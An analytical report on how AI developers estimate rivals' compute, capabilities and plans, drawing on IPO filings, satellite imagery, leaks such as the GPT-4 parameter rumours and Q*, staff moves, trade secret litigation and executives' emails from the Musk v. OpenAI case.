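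An analyst could also estimate a company's capacity from its financial records, by dividing its investment by the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI puts that capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networks. But the method fails for a company that rents its capacity. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, which would pay for about 13 MW. By the end of June, the company had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

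Rent is more informative. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $1 billion pays for about 57,000 of them for a year. At Epoch's price range of $1.50 to $3, it pays for 38,000 to 76,000. A large customer may get a better price, and Anthropic also rents chips from Google and Amazon, which have different prices and speeds.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, published on 26 October 2026, gave competitors much more detail than they usually get. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. Outsiders disagree about its future commitments. Forlini (2026) reports a figure of up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a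 Reuters figure of at least $518 billion and a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion. These totals cover different sets of contracts, and Anthropic redacted one of its totals from the public version. OpenAI submitted its filing confidentially, so Anthropic can't study its accounts in the same way.

### Do labs watch each other's compute?

There is better evidence that AI developers compare their compute with rivals' than of how they gather the information. In 2024 xAI built its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, in about three months. The Information's *How Elon Musk’s Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals* reports that the speed caused anxiety and confusion among leaders at competitors such as OpenAI. Employees of a data centre competitor, which may not have been an AI developer, flew over the site several times in a propeller plane, taking photographs. They noted the gas turbines that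 powered it and looked for clues about its cooling, much as Epoch's analysts do with satellite images.

The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of data centre activity that relies partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The clearest example of a lab estimating a rival's compute is a memo that OpenAI sent to investors in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Kim reviewed the memo, which had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI put its own capacity at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW in 2025, and predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI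 concluded that its lead was growing.

OpenAI wanted investors to believe that its expensive building programme had been wise, and both companies were moving towards stock-market listings. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that his company was spending somewhat less than some competitors, so the two companies agreed on the direction of the gap. Its size is less certain. OpenAI's figures put its own capacity in 2025 at 36% above Anthropic's, a difference smaller than the error Epoch allows for a single site. Errors partly cancel across many sites, but an outsider also has to estimate how much of each site Anthropic rents.

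According to The Edge Singapore, OpenAI's memo also cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that a shortage of compute might have influenced Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos. Anthropic later confirmed in its filing that customers wanted more compute than it had. That supports the claim of a shortage, but doesn't show that the shortage was why Anthropic limited access.

Another problem with OpenAI's April forecasts for 2026 and 2027 was that they could not have included contracts Anthropic signed later. Between May and October, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity from SpaceX, xAI's parent company, through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Anthropic's filing doesn't give its capacity in gigawatts, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's estimate for 2025 was right.

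### Why more compute need not mean a better model

GPT-5, released about six months after GPT-4.5, was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times more compute than the one before. A competitor that extended this pattern would have wrongly expected a far larger training run, even if it had known about every chip OpenAI rented.

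Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI changed how it trained its models. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Until 2024 they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason made post-training much more productive, so a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding.

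A competitor could also have made the opposite mistake and concluded that OpenAI was cutting back. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Developers spend most of their compute budgets on things other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion running models for users, so final training runs took only about 7% of its total compute spending that year. The illustration assumes that a third of the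 chips are used for the final run, which may be fair for one site but would be far too high for a whole company over a year.

The split between serving customers and research also varies. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. A rival that saw Anthropic's total compute bill but assumed the old split would have underestimated how much was left for research.

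xAI had Colossus and still struggled to turn compute into leading models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Elon Musk admitted in March 2026 that xAI "was not built right first time around", as measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, reports. Anthropic provides the opposite example. Two months after OpenAI told investors about its compute advantage, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored at least as well as OpenAI's best released model.

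Large differences in compute still matter a great deal. *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't close the whole gap through clever research, copying or distillation (training on a stronger model's answers). Distillation might make their compute go several times further. The evidence is limited, and DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But a tenfold gap in compute is a reasonable basis for expecting a rival to stay behind, unlike the 36% gap in OpenAI's memo.

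### What a rival could train in the next year or two

Compute evidence is better for working out what a rival can't yet do than what it has done. If OpenAI was right that Anthropic had 1.4 GW in 2025, and that figure is the total power of its sites, Anthropic could have run about 800,000 H100s, using Epoch's usual allowance for cooling. Using all of them to train one model for 90 days at 35% utilisation would have taken about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No company would stop serving customers for three months, so the real run would be much smaller. The same calculation with 8 GW, the top of OpenAI's forecast for the end of 2027, gives about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so a developer making a cautious estimate would set the limit higher.

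A developer can also estimate the limit for future years, because data centres take time to build. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that sites in Epoch's data take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. A developer can therefore already see many of the large sites that could be running next year. Planned sites are often delayed. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and OpenAI paused its British Stargate project in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. A limit that counts every planned site will therefore usually be too high, which is the safer error for a developer that doesn't want to be surprised by a rival.

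A company that builds quickly can exceed the limit. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis's finding that xAI's second Memphis site reached 200 MW in six months, while comparable projects by other companies took around 15. A rival can also gain capacity within weeks by renting a finished site, as Anthropic did with SpaceX. The limit is more reliable for the whole industry than for one company, because renting moves chips between developers without adding to the total.

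## How reliable are leaks, rumours and hiring moves?

Satellite images can help a developer estimate how many chips a rival has, but they don't show which training methods the rival's researchers have found to work. Developers get that kind of information from new employees, investors, suppliers, journalists, friends at other companies and occasional accidental disclosures. It can reach them months before a release, but it can also be old or garbled, and the person passing it on may have a motive for sharing it.

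### How information gets out

| Channel | What it usually carries | How it usually distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who change employer | Ideas, including ones that failed | Covers one team's work and ages from the day they leave |
| Investors | Results and plans | The company chose them to raise money |
| Suppliers | The size and date of an order | The supplier has to guess what the customer will build |
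| Journalists | The existence of a project, or a change of plan | Anonymous sources have motives, and technical details get lost |
| Accidental disclosures | Documents and code | Drafts may be out of date, or written as advertising |
| Social contact | Ideas and rough numbers | Nobody knows where the story started |

Some investors have stakes in several labs. Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI, and Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI, both agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic. These stakes don't necessarily give them access to every lab's secrets. Altman has said under oath that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose it if they made non-passive investments in a competitor. Investors mostly see what a company shows them to raise money, such as the capacity figures in OpenAI's April 2026 memo, and some of that soon reaches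 reporters.

Journalists are good at establishing that a project exists or a plan has changed, as when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a competitor reading the story usually can't tell whether the source ran the project or heard about it secondhand.

Rivals could also steal information. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which players run governments and AI companies competing to build very powerful AI. Theft of models or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. This is evidence of what players think a competitor would do in a race, but weak evidence of how often real labs steal.

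### Four leaks and what became of them

The least accurate of these leaks came from a supplier, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras. In August 2021 he told WIRED that, from talking to OpenAI, he expected GPT-4 to have about 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion. A later blog post, The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, traces the rumour to that interview, and its author admits helping to spread it a month after it.

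Altman soon contradicted Feldman, but the number was still spreading widely on social media in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. Altman then called it "complete bullshit", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. The best later figure is 1.8 trillion parameters, so the rumoured number was about 56 times as large. Feldman had also said that GPT-4 wouldn't be ready for several years, but OpenAI finished training it a year later. A competitor who believed him would have overestimated the model's size and underestimated how soon it was coming. Feldman may have honestly repeated what he had heard, but his company was then promoting hardware for models of about that size.

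The 1.8 trillion figure comes from another leak. In June 2023 George Hotz, who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight "experts" with 220 billion parameters each, a total of 1.76 trillion. This design, called a mixture of experts, uses only some of the experts for each token (a word or part of a word), which reduces the computation needed to run the model. Soumith Chintala, a senior researcher at Meta, replied that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it out loud. So at least one person at a rival lab had probably heard the story before the public did.

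In July Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published a much fuller account for SemiAnalysis. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarises it. The model had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters, two of which worked on each token, and OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. The total is almost the same as Hotz's, but the difference in structure matters to anyone estimating training compute, which takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

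6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That figure is a little low because it leaves out the parts of the model that every token uses. If two of Hotz's larger experts processed each token instead, the figure would be twice as high.

OpenAI has never confirmed either version. In a March 2024 speech, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave GPT-4's size as about 1.8 trillion parameters (AIwire, 2024). Nvidia supplied the chips, so Huang may have known the figure, or he may have been repeating the leak. The total is probably right, but the other details are less certain. For example, SemiAnalysis put the training cost at $63 million, while Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Perhaps SemiAnalysis counted only the final run and Altman counted the whole project.

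Even if every detail was right, the leak described a model that was almost a year old. Readers could also easily infer too much from it. Patel and Wong concluded that OpenAI had kept the design secret because others could replicate it, and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic, Inflection, Character and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 "in the near term". Anthropic took about eight months, and Inflection and Character had not clearly done it by the time their leaders left for Microsoft and Google in 2024.

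The reports about OpenAI's Q* project were partly right. On 22 November 2023, as Altman returned to OpenAI after its board fired him, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. RNZ's republished version, *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), attributes the story to two people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* adds that Reuters had not seen the letter, and that a source told The Verge the board never received one.

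The project was real. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI acknowledged Q* in an email to staff after Reuters contacted the company. Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak". In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released the result as o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Other leading labs have since adopted the same general approach.

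A competitor could have underestimated or overestimated Q* from the story. Q* could reportedly solve simple mathematics problems, and a lab that dismissed it because that sounded unimpressive would have missed the most important change in training methods in years. A lab that believed the talk of a threat to humanity would have expected something far more powerful than o1-preview, and much sooner. The leak gave competitors about ten months' notice that OpenAI had made progress on reasoning, but very little information about how.

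Anthropic leaked the existence of Claude Mythos by mistake. Its website software made uploaded files public by default, which exposed almost 3,000 unpublished files. One was a draft blog post announcing the model, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. In the draft, Anthropic said that it had finished training Mythos, that the model was expensive to run, and that it scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. When Nolan asked, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers and called it the most capable it had built.

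This leak was accurate. Anthropic announced Mythos within weeks, in April, and METR put an early version's time horizon at 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. But the document was a draft advertisement, which is weaker evidence than an internal test report. It also claimed that Mythos was far ahead of any other model in cybersecurity, which Anthropic couldn't have known about models its rivals hadn't released. The draft used a second name, Capybara, apparently for the same model, so a careless reader might have thought Anthropic had two models.

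Days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, which it blamed on human error in packaging a release. The leak didn't include the Claude model itself, but Fortune (2026) considered it potentially more damaging because some of Claude Code's abilities come from the software around the model. Competitors could study that software directly instead of relying on someone's account of it.

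Three of the four leaks were right that something existed, and the fourth was about a model that people already expected. The leaks were less reliable about how capable the model was or what it would lead to. We can't calculate an error rate from four well-known cases, because people forget the dull leaks that came to nothing.

### What a new employee knows

An engineer who changes jobs has a good idea of what the old employer was working on. Even someone who copies no files and keeps every confidentiality agreement will have a sense of which experiments are worth trying. Knowing what failed may be as useful as knowing what worked, because companies rarely publish their failures and not repeating them can save the new employer months.

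California, where several of the leading American labs are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so someone can leave one lab and start at another within days. A new hire's knowledge of their old lab will be detailed but narrow. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, it allowed staff to discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had permission to know about it. An engineer from another team might have known less about o1 than a well-connected journalist.

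A new hire's knowledge of a rival also goes out of date. At the recent pace of frontier development, someone who left the rival six months ago may be a model generation behind. General lessons, such as how the rival organises its experiments, probably stay useful longer than knowledge of its best model.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1, also in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic therefore probably learned more about both companies from new employees than they learned about Anthropic.

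Meta's recruiting in 2025 is a test of how much such knowledge helps. After the disappointing launch of Llama 4, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI lab. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the lab on 30 June, he named 11 recruits. Seven came from OpenAI, and some of them had worked on its reasoning models.

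The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out about nine months later and was almost five months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's scores. Nobody knows how Meta would have done without these recruits, and it was also spending heavily on chips. Still, hiring people who knew how OpenAI built its reasoning models wasn't enough for Meta to catch up with OpenAI quickly.

Recruiting also gave OpenAI information about Meta. OpenAI knew who had left and what they had worked on, so it could make a good guess at what Meta would try next. At least two researchers returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta and could tell their colleagues what the new lab was like.

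### What courts have found

The dispute between xAI and OpenAI shows how hard it is to establish what a company has learned from a rival's staff. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, claiming he had taken secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) says xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version of the suit in February 2026. According to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026), xAI had not alleged that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal secrets, or that the former employees used any after they arrived.

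xAI tried again with a narrower claim, about a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that he had revealed the reinforcement learning and post-training techniques behind Grok 4. Lin dismissed this version in June, and did not allow xAI to amend it. As Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reports, she considered it routine to ask candidates about their past work. Li denies wrongdoing. OpenAI says that he never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

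Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* identifies two weaknesses in xAI's case. xAI had to show that OpenAI's engineers knew, or had reason to know, that they were hearing trade secrets. It relied on a slide that Li had allegedly marked "confidential", but the word could have referred to his promise to keep the recruitment process private. Lin also held that a company is not liable merely for passively receiving trade secrets.

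Lin was deciding whether xAI's allegations were strong enough to go ahead, so her rulings don't establish what OpenAI's engineers heard. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* (Beck Reed Riden) notes that the court also did not address how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used a stolen technique. xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal, according to *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* (Blumberg). *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that on 30 September the court refused OpenAI's request for $1 million in legal fees because xAI's claims, though inadequate, were not "objectively specious".

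xAI's complaint also contained an estimate of OpenAI's progress. It said that OpenAI was "lagging" in the techniques Li understood, and knew that its next update to ChatGPT "could not compete" with Grok 4 on complex reasoning. If that meant GPT-5, the claim was at best half right. GPT-5 came out less than a month after Grok 4 and set a new record on Epoch AI's index, although Grok 4 did better on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, with about 16% to GPT-5's 10%. A complaint is a poor source for this kind of estimate anyway, since xAI needed to give OpenAI a motive for theft.

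Apple has made more specific allegations about OpenAI's recruiting, though they concern devices, not AI models. When it sued on 10 July 2026, more than 400 of its former employees had joined OpenAI's hardware division, according to The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*. Apple claims that interviewers used its internal codenames to ask about plans for unreleased products, and told candidates to bring in real components for "show and tell". OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets and asked the court in August to dismiss the case. If Apple's account is true, OpenAI could have learned about Apple's plans even from candidates it didn't hire.

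### What a wave of departures shows

Outsiders often treat a group of resignations as a sign that a lab is in trouble, and sometimes they are right. Most of the 11 people who founded xAI with Elon Musk had left by March 2026, when he admitted that the company had not been built right the first time. OpenAI's lawyers were not neutral when they told the court that xAI was "hemorrhaging talent", but the departures and Musk's admission both suggested that the lab was in trouble.

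Senior departures from OpenAI in 2024 could have misled competitors into thinking its research was faltering. On 25 September, its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, its chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a vice-president of research, Barret Zoph, all announced that they were leaving. Less than three months later, OpenAI announced its o3 results.

People leave for better pay, to start a company, after an argument with the boss or over safety worries, all of which can happen when the lab's models are good. Someone may even leave because a big project has just succeeded. Departures are more informative when several people leave the same team before its work is finished, especially if they take similar jobs elsewhere for no more money. Outsiders can see from public profiles where people went, but they seldom know what those people were paid or how the project was going.

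### Counting one report three times

A developer may hear the same rumour from a journalist, an investor and a new employee, and feel much surer of it than after hearing it once. The added confidence is reasonable only if the three learned of it separately.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a rival has made a breakthrough. Suppose also that a report of a breakthrough is three times as likely if the rival has made one as if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by three.

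| Evidence | Odds of a breakthrough | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three independent reports | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Three reports from one original source | 3 to 9 | 25% |

If all three reports come from one person, the second and third add no evidence, because they would have appeared whether or not that person was right. A developer that treats them as independent will be 75% sure when it should be 25% sure.

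Many real cases fall in between. A second journalist might check the story with someone else before repeating it, so the repetition would add some evidence. If the second and third reports each multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the probability comes to 43%. The multiplier of 3 for the first report can also be too high. If rumours of a breakthrough circulate before almost every launch, a report might be only 1.5 times as likely when there has been a breakthrough as when there hasn't, and it would raise the probability from 10% to only 14%.

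The Q* story shows how easily one report could be mistaken for several. Fortune's *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) covered the letter to OpenAI's board, as did RNZ and The Decoder. All three got the news from Reuters, so they count as one report of the letter. The Information also wrote about the breakthrough but not the letter, so the breakthrough was better supported, provided that The Information's sources were not the same people who had talked to Reuters.

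Readers usually can't check whether a story's sources are independent, because journalists protect their identities. A lab can ask the people it talks to directly how they know and who told them. If an investor and a new employee both heard the story at the same dinner, the lab should count it once.

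## How well have American labs judged one another?

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, and the US government's antitrust case against Google have revealed much of what technology executives privately thought of their rivals. Most of the evidence is emails whose writers didn't expect outsiders to read them, so it is a better guide to their beliefs than a launch speech. But many of the emails were also written to argue for more spending, which gave the writers a reason to make competitors sound threatening.

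The selection isn't neutral either. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's case, calls the latest batch a partial record selected to support his claims. OpenAI published other emails to defend itself. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges messages from both sources by date.

### OpenAI's founders and DeepMind

OpenAI's founders started it partly because they expected Google to develop advanced AI first. Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI company run by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015.

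That morning Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote two months later that OpenAI had given the founding team an extra $100,000 each the day after the launch. The rumour had some basis, since Brockman also mentioned the sums Google had offered Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research. Neither email shows whether DeepMind made offers to everyone. OpenAI spent the money before it could find out, which was probably sensible because the company had little besides its staff.

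In February 2016, Musk thought the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind", by which he seems to have meant AI with general human-level intelligence, would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. He based this on DeepMind's resources. Three days later he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and was obviously making major progress. DeepMind had announced the previous month that its AlphaGo program had beaten a professional Go player.

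Three years later DeepMind had nothing like a general human-level AI. Its best-known systems played board games and StarCraft or predicted the shapes of proteins. This doesn't prove Musk wrong, because he had given it only a 10% chance. But he had also told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", so they had reason to think his figure was high. Sutskever's reply the same morning has proved more accurate. He listed several unsolved problems and noted that the field was "doing pretty badly with language right now".

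OpenAI's founders also worried about what DeepMind would do if it succeeded. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* describes other trial documents that mention Hassabis repeatedly. DeepMind never got the kind of lead that would have shown whether the fear was reasonable.

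### Counting Google's chips and papers

In July 2017 Sutskever made the most specific estimate in the founders' emails, which OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. He wanted to increase OpenAI's stock of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, from 600 to 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, had around 100,000, and that Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000. He also believed DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo. Some of this sounds like gossip, such as his remark that Google Brain's experiments "apparently" used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind.

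His figures were inconsistent with his conclusion that Google Brain had ten or a hundred times more GPUs than anyone else. By his own numbers, it had 167 times as many as OpenAI but only five to seven times as many as Facebook. Facebook, now Meta, later disclosed that a cluster it designed in 2017 had 22,000 GPUs, so his figure for the company was at least plausible. In December 2017, DeepMind reported that it had used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, to generate practice games for AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Sutskever may have heard the right number but mistaken the type of chip, or the match may be a coincidence. Google has never published a number that could confirm his figure of 100,000 GPUs for Google Brain.

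Sutskever was right that Google had far more computing power than OpenAI, but he overestimated what computing power would achieve. In the same email he predicted that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years.

Musk's gloomiest estimates followed a count of research papers. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, told Musk by email that Google had submitted 83 papers to ICLR, a leading AI conference. The top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Karpathy warned that the count was an imperfect measure because some companies don't prioritize publishing. Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's other leaders 42 minutes later and told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

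Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. He preferred to count major demonstrations of working systems, and found one from each lab in the previous five years: DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's program for one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Each man had chosen the measure that supported his case. Both measures had little to do with language models, which turned out to matter most.

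Karpathy sent Musk a better argument that night. He estimated that DeepMind's operating costs were around $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and guessed that they had since reached about $500 million a year. The guess was reasonable and perhaps low, since DeepMind's accounts later showed a loss of about £470 million for 2018. Karpathy couldn't see how OpenAI could match that spending unless it attached itself to Tesla. He also argued that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google, because a large company could copy any published advance almost at once and apply it at scale.

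Copying went the other way too. In June 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, a design for language models, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. A count of Google's papers therefore measured both its discoveries and how much it had made available to rivals.

### "0%. Not 1%."

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. On 26 December that year, he wrote to his former colleagues that, without "a dramatic change in execution and resources", the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He added that raising several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately".

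OpenAI (2024) said publicly during the lawsuit that Musk, when he left, put its probability of success at zero. Musk's December email is harder to call wrong, because its forecast applied only if OpenAI didn't change, and OpenAI did. It set up a company with a cap on investors' profits in March 2019, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July. OpenAI's other founders also thought they would need billions a year.

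Musk's claim about money is easier to test. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more. When OpenAI alarmed Google by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, Microsoft, its main backer, had been providing less than $1 billion a year for a little over three years. Microsoft's $10 billion investment came in January 2023. Musk was right that OpenAI needed far more money, but he underestimated what it could do with the amount it got.

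Altman had also told Musk, nine days before Musk's email, that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and hoped to have "a good dialogue bot" and a system that could write short stories within a year. This was one item in an update that also covered Dota, robot hands and simulated games of laser tag. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable short stories, seven weeks after Musk's email, but the dialogue bot took almost four years.

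It is unclear whether Musk believed his own forecasts. He had an obvious interest in making a bleak one in January 2018, because he was proposing to expand Tesla's AI work. The day after making it, he wrote that Tesla was the only path that could hope to compete with Google. By December he had left OpenAI's board and had less to gain, and he ended that month's email by saying he hoped he was wrong.

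Altman was also pessimistic in private. Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes messages from court records, quotes him as writing on 1 October 2020 that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". OpenAI had announced GPT-3 four months earlier and finished training GPT-4 less than two years later. Altman now appears to have overestimated DeepMind, at least in language models. He was negotiating a new investment from Microsoft by the following February, so he would have benefited if people believed his estimate.

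### Microsoft dismisses one lab and fears another

Microsoft's executives were unimpressed by OpenAI at first. In 2017 OpenAI wanted a huge amount of computing power from Microsoft to train AI for Dota 2, and Altman promised Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the cost and refused. By January 2018 Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, was telling colleagues that he had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" when he visited OpenAI the year before. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", but noted that it was very quickly gaining credibility among AI researchers. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) describes this email thread, which became evidence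 at trial.

Shum was right that OpenAI had no AGI breakthrough in 2017 or 2018. Microsoft's mistake was judging OpenAI by the Dota 2 project it was asked to pay for, because OpenAI's value came from its language models. After Microsoft refused to subsidise the project, OpenAI used Google's cloud and beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. Microsoft eventually committed $13 billion to OpenAI.

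By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind, mainly because he had looked closely at how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. In an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, first released in the Google antitrust case as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he wrote that this had made him "very, very worried". He also admitted that he had been wrong to be highly dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing at games.

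His best evidence was Microsoft's attempt to copy BERT, a language model Google had published that helps a search engine interpret questions. Microsoft tried to train the largest version, which had 340 million parameters. Even with Google's design to follow, this took about six months because Microsoft's computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so by the time Microsoft had its copy, Google had spent a year putting the model into products and building larger ones. Microsoft had also seen the effects in its competitive analysis. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had jumped by ten percentage points, and Gmail's sentence completion was getting "scarily good".

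This is much better evidence than a count of papers, because Microsoft had timed itself repeating its rival's work and had measured the rival's products. But Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale", when the evidence supported only a lag of about a year on one model. Eight months later Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, 50 times as many as the largest BERT. It was the largest language model anyone had published, though Google may have had bigger ones in private. Scott had overestimated Google's lead if scale means the size of the largest model, but he may have been right if it includes skilled staff and well-designed data centres, which take longer to build.

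Scott's email argued for investment, and Nadella forwarded it to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as an explanation of "why I want us to do this". Confino (2024) credits the exchange with kick-starting Microsoft's investment in AI. Gates, however, wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. In a confidential memo that month, Scott and Hood asked the board to approve the $1 billion for OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Scott warned in the memo that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and that building its own programme would be "time-consuming and risky".

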